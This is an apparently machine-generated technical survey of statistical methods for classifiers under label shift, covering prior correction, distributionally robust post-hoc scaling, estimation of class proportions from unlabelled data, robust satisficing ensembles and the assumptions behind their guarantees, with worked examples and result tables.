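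### Correcting for known proportions

A learner who knows the new proportions does not need a worst case. By Bayes' theorem, p(x|k) = p(k|x)p(x)/p_k, and label shift leaves the left-hand side unchanged. Writing the same equation for q and rearranging gives

$$q(k\mid x)=\frac{(q_k/p_k)\,p(k\mid x)}{\sum_j (q_j/p_j)\,p(j\mid x)} .$$

The learner multiplies the predicted probability of each class by q_k/p_k, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When the bank's complaints rise from 10% to 40% of messages, the factors are 4 for complaints and 2/3 for everything else. A message that had a 20% probability of being a complaint before the outage now has a 60% probability, so the most likely class changes.

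For a neural network, the correction adds log(q_k/p_k) to the score of each class after training, whereas Choi and Seo subtract it during training. Correcting afterwards takes less computation, since one trained model can be adjusted for any number of class mixes. But the result is exact only if the model's probabilities are exact for the training mix.

### A ball around target proportions

Forecasts are rarely exact. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers Under Prior Shifts*, therefore combine the correction with a worst case. Their ambiguity set is a ball around target proportions q̄, which the user supplies or sets equal for all classes by default:

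$$\min_f\ \max_{q:\ \mathrm{KL}(q\|\bar q)\le r}\ \sum_k q_kR_k(f).$$

Moving the centre can change the choice of classifier even at a radius of zero. In the three-class example, the first classifier has the lower risk at the training proportions, but the second has the lower risk at equal proportions (0.183, compared with 0.217). A ball around the new centre may also exclude the training distribution. The training proportions have a KL divergence of 0.30 from equal proportions, so a ball with a radius below 0.30 gives no guarantee if the class proportions stay the same as in training.

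The method rescales the trained network's predictions without changing the network. To justify this, Wei and colleagues assume a proper loss, such as cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. For any fixed q, the best predictions are then the true training probabilities after the correction to q, and the robust solution has the same form for some q in the ball. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the learner therefore only has to find one number per class.

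The search uses a labelled validation set and repeats three steps:

1. Raise the price λ on divergence if the current q is outside the ball, and lower it if q is inside.
2. Measure the class risks R_k on the validation set, and make q_k proportional to q̄_k exp(R_k/λ).
3. Multiply the network's probabilities by q_k/p_k and rescale them, which changes the class risks for the next round.

The second step is the exponential tilt from the KL dual, with q̄ in place of p. The final classifier averages the predictions from all rounds.

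Wei and colleagues prove a bound on how far this classifier's worst-case loss can exceed the lowest possible value. The first part of the bound is a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of validation examples. The second is the average difference between the network's probabilities and the true ones, which more validation data does not reduce. This second part can be large even for a perfectly calibrated model, although they describe it as a measure of calibration. For example, a model that predicts the training set's class proportions for every example is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities may be far from the true ones for each x.

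The theorem also requires enough validation examples of every class. With ten classes, the rarest making up 1% of the data, a guarantee at 95% confidence requires about 4,800 examples. With a hundred equally common classes, it requires about 6,600, more than the 5,000 used in the experiments. The proof assumes that q moves by small gradient steps, whereas the experiments set q directly to the tilt in step 2.

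### Results of post-hoc scaling

Wei and colleagues removed training images from some classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained a small ResNet five times with each method. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the most imbalanced version, in which the largest class had a hundred times as many training images as the smallest. Post-hoc logit adjustment is a form of the correction to equal proportions.

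| Method | CIFAR-10: equal mix | CIFAR-10: worst class | CIFAR-100: equal mix | CIFAR-100: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.3 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| ADVSHIFT | 69.4 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 2.1 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 77.9 | 63.2 | 43.7 | 3.4 |
| Post-hoc ball, r = 0.9 | 80.2 | 71.6 | 43.2 | 8.6 |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from moving the centre. Logit adjustment alone raised worst-class accuracy by 27 points, and the ball added another 8. ADVSHIFT did much worse, but Zhang and colleagues centre its ball on the training proportions, which are far from the equal mix in the test. On CIFAR-100, the ball raised worst-class accuracy by 5 points and lowered accuracy on the equal mix by half a point, which is less than the variation between runs.

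The 2.2-point gain on the equal mix of CIFAR-10 is surprising. If the network's probabilities were accurate, the correction to equal proportions would already give the best possible accuracy on that mix, and a ball could only lower it. The gain suggests that the new scaling factors also fixed errors in the network's probabilities. The balanced validation set had about 500 images of each class, while the rarest class had at most 50 images in training. The other methods used the validation set for tuning but did not fit a factor for each class to it.

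The paper also reports the lowest accuracy over a KL ball of radius 1 around equal class proportions, but the figures for its own method on CIFAR-10 cannot be right. This ball allows one class to grow from 10% to 69% of the data. In the least imbalanced version, where the largest class is ten times the size of the smallest, the method's accuracy is 82.2% on the worst class and 89.2% on average. Its lowest accuracy over the ball is therefore at most 84.6%, but the paper gives 86.2%. The same problem occurs at the other two ratios, but not for any of the competing methods.

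Class factors cannot correct errors that depend on something other than the class. On CelebA, where the groups combine hair colour and gender, scaling the ordinary model's predictions raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 79.4% but lowered accuracy at the training proportions from 95.3% to 90.7%. Group DRO, which was trained with group labels, reached 88.2% on the worst group and 92.6% at the training proportions.

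### Estimating the proportions from unlabelled data

If the learner has unlabelled examples from the place of use, the data can supply the centre. Let C_ij be the share of labelled training examples that belong to class j and for which the classifier predicts class i. Let s_i be the share of the unlabelled examples for which it predicts class i, and let w_j = q_j/p_j be the unknown weight of class j. Under label shift,

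$$\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j=s_i\quad\text{for each } i .$$

In the bank example, the solution gives complaints a weight of 4 and other messages a weight of 2/3. These are the same factors as in the correction, so the learner can apply them directly.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* proposes an estimator called LEIP, which processes the unlabelled examples in order of confidence. It first counts how often each class occurs among the most confident predictions. If the classifier finds 80% of the examples in its worst class, for instance, this first count covers the most confident 80% of predictions. LEIP then takes the remaining examples one at a time, corrects each one's probabilities with the current estimate of the class proportions, and adds the most likely class to the count. Finally, it applies the finished estimate to all the examples and counts again.

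The table compares LEIP with EM and a regularised version of the confusion-matrix estimator on CIFAR-10, under a severe shift and with 2,500 validation images. It gives the mean squared error of the weights in thousandths.

| Calibration of the classifier | Confusion matrix | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Temperature scaling with class offsets | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

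LEIP was the most accurate estimator only after the calibration that also corrects an offset for each class. The confusion-matrix estimator depends much less on calibration because it uses direct measurements of the classifier's mistakes. Its advantage on uncalibrated models comes partly from how the paper computes the weights for EM and LEIP, which is to divide their estimated proportions by the classifier's average predictions. Dividing by the counted class proportions instead made both methods more accurate than the confusion-matrix estimator on these models.

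Better estimates hardly improved the adapted classifier. Under the most severe shift, correcting the predictions with any of the three estimates raised accuracy slightly, and under milder shifts the change was not significant. Average recall, the mean of the per-class accuracies, fell markedly under the severe shift. The paper concludes that current adaptation methods are not consistently effective. But average recall is the accuracy on an equal mix of classes, so adapting to a very different mix should lower it. An adapted classifier is better for the mix it was adapted to and may be worse for others, which is a reason to protect it against errors in the estimate.

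### Turning sampling error into constraints

The shares C_ij and s_i come from finite samples, so the equation for the weights is never exactly right. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, put a confidence interval around every share and keep all the weights that are compatible with the intervals. Writing underlines for lower ends and overlines for upper ends, they show that these are exactly the weights with

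$$\sum_j \overline C_{ij}w_j\ \ge\ \underline s_i,\qquad \sum_j \underline C_{ij}w_j\ \le\ \overline s_i,\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

for every i. The reason is simple. For fixed weights, the sum ΣC_ij w_j takes every value between its lowest and highest as the shares vary within their intervals. It can therefore equal some permitted s_i whenever the two ranges overlap. With K classes there are K² + K intervals. If each may fail with probability 0.05/(K² + K), all of them hold together with a probability of at least 95%, and the region then contains the true weights.

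Suppose the bank has 10,000 labelled messages from before the outage and 10,000 unlabelled ones from after it, and estimates that 40% of the later messages are complaints. If we treat the old share of 10% as exact and require the new proportions to add up to 1, the 95% region runs from about 36% to 45%. With only 1,000 messages of each kind, it runs from about 27% to 59%.

Earlier work solved the same equation by Gaussian elimination on intervals, which widens the result at every step. On synthetic data with 200 or more classes, the intervals from elimination were on average about 1,900 times as long as the ones Li and colleagues obtained by linear programming. With 500 classes, their linear programs took less than two seconds. More classes still require more data, because their upper limit on the region's width grows with the fourth power of the number of classes. Halving that limit takes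 four times as many examples.

Li and colleagues use the region to build prediction sets, which should contain the true label 90% of the time. On a collection of news articles, sets based on the estimate alone fell short of 90% under the most extreme shifts, while sets based on the region stayed above it. They also moved a road-scene classifier from Singapore to Boston, where even the true weights gave less than 90% coverage, presumably because the scenes within each class had changed too. The region still gave enough coverage, but only because it was wide enough to absorb some of the other change, and this extra width shrinks as the samples grow.

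### The estimate or the region

The same region can serve as an ambiguity set for class proportions, although Li and colleagues leave this use to future work. The constraints are linear, so the adversary's problem is a linear program, as with intervals. If the class risks are known and the true weights lie in the region, the worst-case risk over the region is an upper bound on the real risk.

The two-class threshold example shows when this is better than adapting to the estimate alone. Suppose the estimate for class 2 is 40% and the region runs from 36% to 45%. The adapted classifier is optimal for 40%, and the robust one is optimal for 45%, the least favourable proportion in the region. The adapted classifier has an excess risk of 0.0025 if the true proportion is 45%, and the robust one has the same excess risk if it is 40%. The original classifier, which is optimal for 10%, has an excess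 risk of 0.09 at a true proportion of 40%. Almost all of the benefit here therefore comes from moving the centre to the estimate, rather than from allowing for the region around it.

If the region runs from 27% to 59%, it includes the least favourable proportion overall, and the robust classifier has a risk of 0.25 whatever the true proportion is. The adapted classifier has a risk of 0.24 if the estimate is right and 0.278 if the true proportion is 59%. It is better unless the true proportion exceeds 45%. A learner who cares about average performance might still prefer it, but one who must guarantee a maximum risk should use the region.

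Adapting to the estimate is therefore better when there are many unlabelled examples, the classifier separates the classes well, and the learner can update the estimate often. Using the region is better when the sample is small or the classifier confuses the classes. Neither accounts for a change that happens after the unlabelled data were collected. When the outage ends and complaints return to 10%, the estimate is wrong and the region from 36% to 45% excludes the true proportion. A learner who cannot update in time has to widen the set to include the old proportions.

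### A target loss in place of a radius

Some users know what loss they can accept but have no idea how far the proportions might move. Robust satisficing starts from such a target, τ, and lets the permitted risk rise with the size of the shift. The fragility φ of a classifier is the smallest rate for which

$$\sum_k q_kR_k\ \le\ \tau+\varphi\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{for every } q .$$

The learner picks the classifier with the lowest fragility. The guarantee covers every class mix, but it weakens as the mix moves away from the training proportions.

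To calculate φ, move the KL term to the left. The inequality holds for every q if the largest value of Σq_kR_k − φ KL(q‖p) is at most τ. The derivation of the KL dual gives this largest value, so the condition is

$$\varphi\log\sum_k p_k\,e^{R_k/\varphi}\ \le\ \tau .$$

As φ increases from zero, the left-hand side falls from the highest class risk towards the training risk. If the target lies between these two risks, the fragility is the only φ that gives equality. If the target is at or above the highest class risk, the fragility is zero. If the target is at or below the training risk and the class risks differ, no finite φ is large enough.

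In the three-class example, φ = 0.2 gives the same exponential factors as γ = 0.2 did for the KL ball, and their average under the training proportions is 2.18. Since 0.2 × log 2.18 = 0.156, a target of 0.156 has a fragility of about 0.2. The risk is then at most 0.156 + 0.2 KL(q‖p) for every q. The table compares this bound with the exact worst-case risk in KL balls of different sizes.

| KL radius | Worst-case risk in the ball | Bound from the line |
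|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.115 | 0.156 |
| 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.176 |
| 0.25 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.356 |
| 2.3 | 0.400 | 0.616 |

The line touches the worst-case curve at a radius of 0.25 and lies above it everywhere else. This follows from the dual, in which every multiplier γ gives a line that bounds the worst-case risk from above at all radii. Setting a radius selects the line that is lowest at that radius, while setting a target selects the line that equals the target at radius zero. For a single classifier, setting a radius and setting a target are therefore two ways of choosing γ.

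They can still select different classifiers. At a target of 0.156, the second classifier in the running example is preferred because its fragility is only about 0.085. At a target of 0.13, it has no finite fragility because its training risk of 0.135 is already above the target, so the first classifier is preferred, with a fragility of 0.47. The preference switches at a target just above 0.14. The target thus replaces the radius in controlling the trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness. Its unit is easier to interpret, but the user still has to choose its value.

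### The Robust Satisficing Ensemble

Cetinkaya and colleagues apply this idea to the weights of the eight language models described earlier. They measure loss by the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The class risk is then a quadratic function of the model weights a:

$$R_k(a)=a^{\top}A_k\,a+b_k^{\top}a+1 .$$

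The matrix A_k records how similar the models' predictions are on examples of class k, and the vector b_k records how much probability each model gives to the right answer. The algorithm computes both once and does not use the individual examples again. It then repeatedly finds the class risks, calculates the fragility, tilts the class proportions accordingly, and minimises the resulting quadratic risk, with a small penalty for moving far from the previous weights. On the HuffPost headlines, the algorithm took 1.4 seconds, compared with 4.7 for Group DRO.

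The equation for φ has no closed solution, so the algorithm uses a series. With R̄ for the training risk, V for the variance of the class risks and M₃ for their third central moment, the leading terms are

$$\varphi\approx\frac{V}{2(\tau-\bar R)}+\frac{M_3}{3V} .$$

In the three-class example with τ = 0.156, these two terms give 0.21, and the exact value is 0.20. Cetinkaya and colleagues expand 1/φ to eight terms and prove that the error shrinks geometrically with the number of terms, but only if the target is close enough to the training risk. Their experiments used high targets, 70% of the way from the training risk to the highest class risk on SST-5 and 62% on TREC, a six-class question dataset. With the target at 70% in the three-class example, the two-term formula gives 0.09 instead of 0.04. Adding terms reduces this error only if the series converges at that target.

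Such a high target also makes the objective nearly the same as minimising the largest class risk. In the three-class example, the tilted proportions put 99% of the weight on class 3. The weight will be less concentrated when the class risks are closer together, but the experiments mostly tested protection against extreme shifts.

The method did best there, as the earlier results on SST-5 showed. The trade-off was better on TREC. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 random splits.

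| Share replaced by the hardest class | Ordinary | Group DRO | Robust Satisficing Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| 0.32 | 74.9 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| 0.57 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| 0.81 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 73.5 |
| 1 | 67.1 | 69.9 | 72.0 |

Compared with ordinary weighting, the ensemble lost 0.9 points on TREC without a shift and gained 4.9 under the most extreme shift. It therefore breaks even at a share of about 0.16, compared with 0.38 on SST-5. At a share of 0.31 on SST-5, all five competing methods that optimise the weights were more accurate than the ensemble, though the 0.3-point gap to Group DRO could be due to chance. At shares of 0.45 and above, the ensemble was significantly more accurate than all five.

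The choice of target may explain much of this. Another robust satisficing method in the comparison used a target only 10% above the ordinary loss, and its results hardly differed from those of ordinary weighting (28.8% against 28.3% on the hardest class of SST-5). When Cetinkaya and colleagues varied their own target on SST-5, their method overtook Group DRO under the extreme shift only at targets above about 0.75, and was best near 0.9. Higher targets also lowered accuracy when there was no shift.

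On SST-5, one of the eight models, gpt-oss-20b, did almost as well as the ensemble. It scored 48.8% without a shift and 35.2% on the hardest class, compared with 48.0% and 36.3% for the ensemble. Averaged over all the shifts, the ensemble led by 0.4 points. On TREC, the ensemble led the best single model by 2.8 points, which is better evidence that combining the models helped.

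## What the guarantees assume

The methods described so far share one guarantee, that the loss in use is at most the worst-case risk. When the adversary controls only the class proportions, the argument behind it is short. Write R̂_k for the risk that the learner measures on class k. Then

$$\text{loss in use}=\sum_k q_kR_k\ \le\ \max_{q'\in\mathcal Q}\sum_k q'_kR_k\ \approx\ \max_{q'\in\mathcal Q}\sum_k q'_k\hat R_k .$$

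This chain needs four premises:

- The new class proportions q lie in the ambiguity set 𝒬.
- The features within each class keep their distribution, so each R_k is the same in use as in training.
- The measured class risks are close to the true ones.
- The loss in the formula is the loss that the user cares about.

If an assumption fails, worst-case training may still produce a better classifier, but the worst-case risk no longer bounds the loss. How much of the guarantee is lost depends on which assumption fails.

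### Proportions outside the set

If the class proportions q in deployment fall just outside the uncertainty set, the risk can exceed the worst-case risk over the set only slightly. Suppose moving a share t of the total probability between classes would bring q into the set. Because the risk is linear in the proportions, the risk under q exceeds the worst-case risk by at most t times the difference between the highest and lowest class risks.

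In the three-class example, the interval bounds limit class 3 to 20% and give a worst-case risk of 0.165. If class 3 reaches 30% and the proportions become (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the risk is 0.185. These proportions lie 0.1 outside the set and the class risks differ by at most 0.35, so the risk could be at most 0.165 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.20. The fragility bound of robust satisficing covers every class mix, so it doesn't assume that the true proportions lie within the set, but at large shifts it is much looser than the exact worst case.

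### Changes within the classes

Let d_k be the total variation distance between the old and the new features of class k, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss is the integral of the probability that the loss exceeds t, for t from 0 to 1. Each of these probabilities changes by at most d_k, so the class risk also rises by at most d_k. Adding up over the classes gives

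$$\text{loss in use}\ \le\ \max_{q'\in\mathcal Q}\sum_k q'_kR_k+\sum_k q_kd_k .$$

Suppose the distances in the three-class example are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20. At the worst proportions in the interval set, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the extra term is 0.010 + 0.015 + 0.040 = 0.065, and the bound rises from 0.165 to 0.230. Without more knowledge of the classifier, no smaller correction is safe, because the change could replace examples that have a loss of 0 with examples that have a loss of 1.

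The extra term weights each class by its new proportion, so a shift towards a class also increases how much a change within that class can add to the loss. If 30% of the bank's complaints after the outage mention a failure that no training message mentioned, d is at least 0.30 for complaints. If d is exactly 0.30, the change adds at most 0.03 to the loss when complaints are 10% of messages, and at most 0.12 when they are 40%.

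Total variation, like the KL divergence, can be large even when the features change only slightly. If every photograph becomes slightly brighter, the total variation distance d_k is 1. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between features, d_k can be replaced with L times the transport distance between the class's old and new features. This correction is small when the change in brightness is small. It does not apply to the error rate, which jumps at the decision boundary.

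Changes within a class can also mislead a learner who estimates the new proportions from unlabelled data. Before the outage, the bank's model flagged 80% of complaints and 5% of other messages. Suppose the new wording lowers the first rate to 60%, and the true share of complaints is 40%. The model then flags 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 27% of all messages, from which the standard correction estimates a complaint share of (0.27 − 0.05)/0.75, or 29%. The learner cannot detect the error from this calculation. An ambiguity set centred on 29% with a margin of a few points excludes the real proportions, so the change violates both the assumption that each class stays the same internally and the assumption that the set contains the true proportions.

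### Adaptation methods when both change

*RLSbench* (2023) is a benchmark for methods that adapt a classifier to unlabelled data from a new setting. It uses 14 datasets of images, text and tables in which the examples within each class differ between settings in seemingly natural ways. It also varies the class proportions, which gives more than 500 pairs of training and test distributions. The paper calls this combination of changes relaxed label shift.

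The comparison covered about a dozen popular methods. Some train a network to produce features with the same distribution in the original and new data. Others use the model's own predictions as labels for the new data, or adjust the trained model at test time. These methods often beat a classifier trained only on the original data when the class proportions stayed the same, but tended to do worse than it when the proportions shifted severely.

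When label proportions change, the methods that match feature distributions are more certain to fail the more closely they match them. If the features of the bank's messages have the same distribution before and after the outage, any classifier that uses those features must flag the same share of messages in both periods. A classifier that is perfect before the outage flags 10% of messages, and it still flags 10% afterwards, when 40% are complaints. It must therefore be wrong on at least 30% of all messages after the outage.

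The benchmark also tests two corrections that work with most of the methods. The first balances the classes during training, in both the labelled data and the unlabelled data, using predicted labels for the latter. The second reweights the trained classifier using an estimate of the new class proportions. Together, they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under extreme shifts in the proportions, and changed it by less than half a point when there was no shift. IW-CDANN and SENTRY, two methods designed for relaxed label shift, often failed to beat the unadapted classifier, and existing methods with these corrections significantly outperformed them.

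These 2023 results show that robustness to changed features can disappear when the label proportions change too, so a user who expects both changes should test a method on both together. The results concern adaptation, and worst-case training may perform differently on the same data.

### A wider assumption about the shift

Tasche studies factorizable joint shift, a family of shifts broader than pure label shift but narrower than arbitrary change, in which a covariate shift follows a label shift. It is called factorizable because the ratio q(x,y)/p(x,y) is a function of x times a function of y.

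Suppose 80% of complaints and 20% of other messages are long. The outage first raises complaints from 10% to 40% of messages, which is a label shift. The bank then opens a new channel that doubles the weight of long messages relative to short ones, whatever their class. Complaints now make up 50% of messages, and 89% of complaints and 33% of other messages are long. The new channel therefore changes both the class proportions and the distribution of features within each class. The distances d_k are 0.09 for complaints and 0.13 for other messages, and the guarantee for label shift weakens by up to 0.11.

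Factorizable joint shift still excludes many changes, because the ratio of the feature densities of any two classes may change only by a constant factor. In the example, that ratio is multiplied by two thirds for both long messages (from 4 to 2.67) and short ones (from 0.25 to 0.167). A new phrase would break this rule if it made certain complaints more common without affecting other messages that contain it.

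Tasche also notes that unlabelled data alone do not identify a factorizable joint shift. If the share of long messages at the bank rises from 26% in training to 44% in use, the rise could come from a pure label shift, with 40% of messages in use being complaints, or from a pure covariate shift, with 15%. A learner who replaces the label shift assumption with this broader one therefore needs other information about the class proportions.

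### Natural shifts outside the ensemble's theorem

The Robust Satisficing Ensemble's guarantee covers only changes in class proportions, but Cetinkaya and colleagues also tested it on two datasets where other things change too. CivilComments contains online comments labelled for toxicity and for the demographic groups they mention, such as religion or gender. The test measures accuracy on the group where the model does worst, but the ensemble's adversary can change only the proportion of toxic comments. HuffPost contains news headlines in nine categories, and the test headlines come from later years than the training headlines. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

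| Method | CivilComments: overall | CivilComments: worst group | HuffPost: overall | HuffPost: worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighting | 70.1 | 56.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Group DRO | 70.6 | 57.7 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Robust Satisficing Ensemble | 72.1 | 59.7 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

The ensemble had the best result in every column and also beat the three other optimised methods, but most of its gain was in overall accuracy. Compared with ordinary weighting, the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments shrank only from 13.3 to 12.4 points, and the gap between overall and worst-year accuracy on HuffPost grew from 1.3 to 1.6 points. Combining eight models added about half a point to the overall accuracy of the best single model, which reached 71.6% on CivilComments and 78.2% on HuffPost.

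These results are encouraging for the ensemble as a way of weighting models, but the theorem does not explain them. Group DRO's results on HuffPost show that protecting against one kind of shift does not reliably protect against another.

### Sampling error and rare classes

The learner knows the class risks only from a finite sample, and the adversary puts weight on rare classes, whose risks are the hardest to measure. Xu and colleagues prove a bound that makes this dependence explicit. With K classes and n training examples, the following holds for all classifiers of a given type at once, with a probability of at least 95%:

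$$\text{worst-case risk}\ \le\ \max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\Big\{\hat R_q+\sum_k q_k\Big(\frac{4KH}{\sqrt{p_kn}}+\frac1{p_k}\sqrt{\frac{\log(20K)}{2n}}\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here R̂_q is the average training loss after weighting each example of class k by q_k/p_k. The constant H measures the model's flexibility, roughly by how well it can fit random labels.

With 10,000 examples and ten classes, the second error term contributes about 0.016 × q_k/p_k for class k. A class that stays at its training share contributes 0.016, whether it is common or rare. If a class with a training share of 1% may grow to 20%, its contribution rises to 0.33. If the other nine classes shrink in proportion, the second term totals 0.44, which is large for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The first error term for the growing class also rises 20-fold, from 0.04H to 0.8H.

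The bound is looser than necessary for a finished classifier. A class with a 1% share has about 100 of the 10,000 examples. If the learner measures the classifier's risk on that class with 100 fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.16 at the same confidence level. At a weight of 20%, this contributes 0.033, a tenth of the figure from the bound. Part of the difference arises because the fresh examples test only one classifier, so the margin needs no allowance for flexibility. The factor 1/p_k also seems avoidable, since an average over the examples of one class has an error proportional to 1/√p_k.

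A user can therefore add a margin to each measured class risk and solve the adversary's problem with the higher values. In the three-class example, suppose the learner measures the class risks on 1,000 fresh examples, with 700, 200 and 100 in the three classes. For 95% confidence in all three risks, the margins are 0.054, 0.101 and 0.143. The worst proportions in the interval set stay the same, but the worst-case risk rises from 0.165 to 0.25. With 10,000 examples, it would rise to 0.19. As with the bound that Frogner and colleagues compute from unlabelled data, the examples must not have been used in training.

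### How fast robust training converges

In a different guarantee, Hu and colleagues compare the classifier that robust training finds with N examples to the one it would find with unlimited data. For divergence balls around the group proportions, they prove that the difference in worst-case risk between the two shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/4). At exactly that rate, halving the difference takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times at the usual rate of N^(−1/2).

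In Hu and colleagues' proof, the slower rate comes from having to estimate the training proportions. An error of size u in those estimates changes the ball itself, and under the proof's bound the worst weights can move by as much as the square root of u. An error in the measured risk of a class moves the weights only in proportion to its size. Since both errors shrink like N^(−1/2), the square root produces N^(−1/4). A learner who knew the training proportions exactly would recover the usual N^(−1/2) rate. Hu and colleagues also note that analyzing one specific divergence might recover it.

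The theorem has several conditions:

- The model's output is linear in its parameters and has bounded gradients, which excludes neural networks trained from end to end.
- The slope of the loss is bounded over the range of outputs.
- The function f that defines the divergence curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, as it does for the KL and Pearson divergences.
- The regularisation penalty does not change arbitrarily fast, and its strength settles at its final value at a rate of at least N^(−1/2).
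- Either the penalty is strongly convex and keeps a positive strength, or the loss itself is curved near the solution.

If the penalty in the last condition does not fade to zero, training converges to the best penalised classifier, whose worst-case risk may not be the lowest possible. If the penalty does fade to zero, the loss has to supply the curvature. The logistic loss and the cross-entropy do so, but the hinge loss does not because it is piecewise linear. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so it cannot be used to calculate the size of the error at a given N.

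### A bound on a different loss

Training usually minimises the worst case of a surrogate loss, while the user wants few errors. A bound on the surrogate implies a bound on the error rate if the loss on every wrong answer is above some positive constant. The bound of Xu and colleagues uses a margin loss that is 1 for every wrong answer, so it limits the error rate directly. With cross-entropy, the right class has a probability of at most one half whenever the answer is wrong, so the loss is at least log 2 and the error rate is at most the average cross-entropy divided by log 2.

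This conversion is often too weak to be useful. Hu and colleagues obtained a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.69 with example-level robust training on the adult dataset, which gives an upper limit of 100% on the error rate. The guarantee for the Robust Satisficing Ensemble, which uses the Brier score, has the same problem. A wrong answer has a Brier score of at least 0.5, so the error rate is at most twice the score. On the SST-5 film reviews, Cetinkaya and colleagues could set the target loss only between 0.65 and 0.94. Twice even the lowest target is more than 1, so the guarantee does not limit the error rate there. The ensemble's good accuracy under shift on SST-5 is an experimental finding and does not follow from its theorem.

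The error rate may be the wrong measure, as it was for the medical test in the first section. If complaints fall from 10% to 1% of the bank's messages, the share of flagged messages that are complaints falls from 64% to 14%, and no bound on the average loss would reveal this drop.

### Bounds for the environment that occurs

Even if all four premises hold, the guarantee only limits the loss, so a robust classifier could stay within that limit and still do worse in use than an ordinary one. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by bounding the excess loss in the environment that actually occurs. Excess loss is the trained model's loss minus the lowest loss that any model of the same type could achieve in that environment. The analysis covers shifts of any kind, measured by transport distance.

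Let W be the transport distance between the training distribution and the one in use, and let L be the largest change in the loss per unit of distance. Each bound has one term for the shift and another for the cost of robustness:

| Method | Term for the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L·W | 0 |
| Transport ball of radius ε | L·max(0, W − ε) | Λ |
| Robust satisficing | φ·W | s |

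Λ is the most the adversary can raise the loss of the best ordinary model within the ball. The slack s is the target loss minus the lowest achievable training loss. The fragility φ, measured here per unit of transport distance, is at most L. All three bounds also include a sampling error and the environment gap, which is the lowest achievable loss in training minus the lowest achievable loss in use. A transport ball thus reduces the distance that counts toward the bound, and robust satisficing reduces the loss added per unit of distance.

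An example from the paper shows the difference. The model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − θz|, and z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training picks θ = 1, which gives a loss of 0 in training but 3 if z is 4 in use. Training against a ball with a radius below 1 also picks θ = 1, and so has the same losses, because lowering θ raises the training loss by more than it reduces the adversary's gain. Robust satisficing with a slack of 0.6 picks θ = 0.4. Its loss is 0.6 at both z = 1 and z = 4, and its bound on the loss at z = 4 is 1.8.

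For the transport ball, the result is weaker than the table suggests, because the bound cannot prove that the robust model does better than the best ordinary model. The ordinary model's loss in use is at most its worst-case loss in the ball plus L times the remaining distance. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss in use from this limit gives the bound on the robust model's excess loss, apart from sampling error. That bound is therefore never below the ordinary model's actual excess loss.

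The two-class threshold example shows that the same reasoning applies to class proportions. The classifier that is robust for class 2 proportions from 0.05 to 0.30 has no excess risk when the proportion is 0.30, while the ordinary classifier has an excess risk of 0.04. The bound on the robust classifier's excess risk is the ordinary classifier's worst-case risk of 0.25 minus the lowest possible risk of 0.21, or 0.04. Robust training is better here, but the bound does not prove it because it equals the ordinary classifier's excess risk. For robust satisficing, the bound can fall below the ordinary model's actual excess loss, as it did at z = 4.

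The bounds require the data to lie in a bounded region and the loss to be bounded and to change by at most L per unit of distance. Because of the last condition, they do not apply to the error rate. The sampling errors in these bounds shrink like n^(−1/2) with n examples, whereas the error in an earlier bound for robust satisficing shrinks like n^(−1/d) with d features. With ten features, halving that earlier error takes about a thousand times as many examples. The constants in the new bounds are still large. With 10,000 examples, one part of the new sampling error for robust satisficing is 0.48 times L times the diameter of the region, which is at least 48% of the range of a model's loss.

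Li, Mao and colleagues also compare the two robust methods when the user has partial information about the shift. If the user knows the shift's size but not its direction, the comparison favours a transport ball whose radius equals that size. This result also assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the parameters and that the training loss rises at least quadratically away from its minimum.

If the user knows the direction of the shift but not its size, both methods start from an assumed size. The bank is in this position if it knows that outages bring more complaints but not how many. Robust satisficing has the smaller bound, up to sampling error, when the assumed distance is at most 1 − φ/L times the true distance. If φ is 0.4L, for example, the assumed distance must be at most 60% of the true one. If the assumed distance is correct or too large, the theory does not determine which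 bound is smaller. For a label shift, however, a radius large enough to contain the shift also raises Λ, because it lets the adversary change many labels in place.
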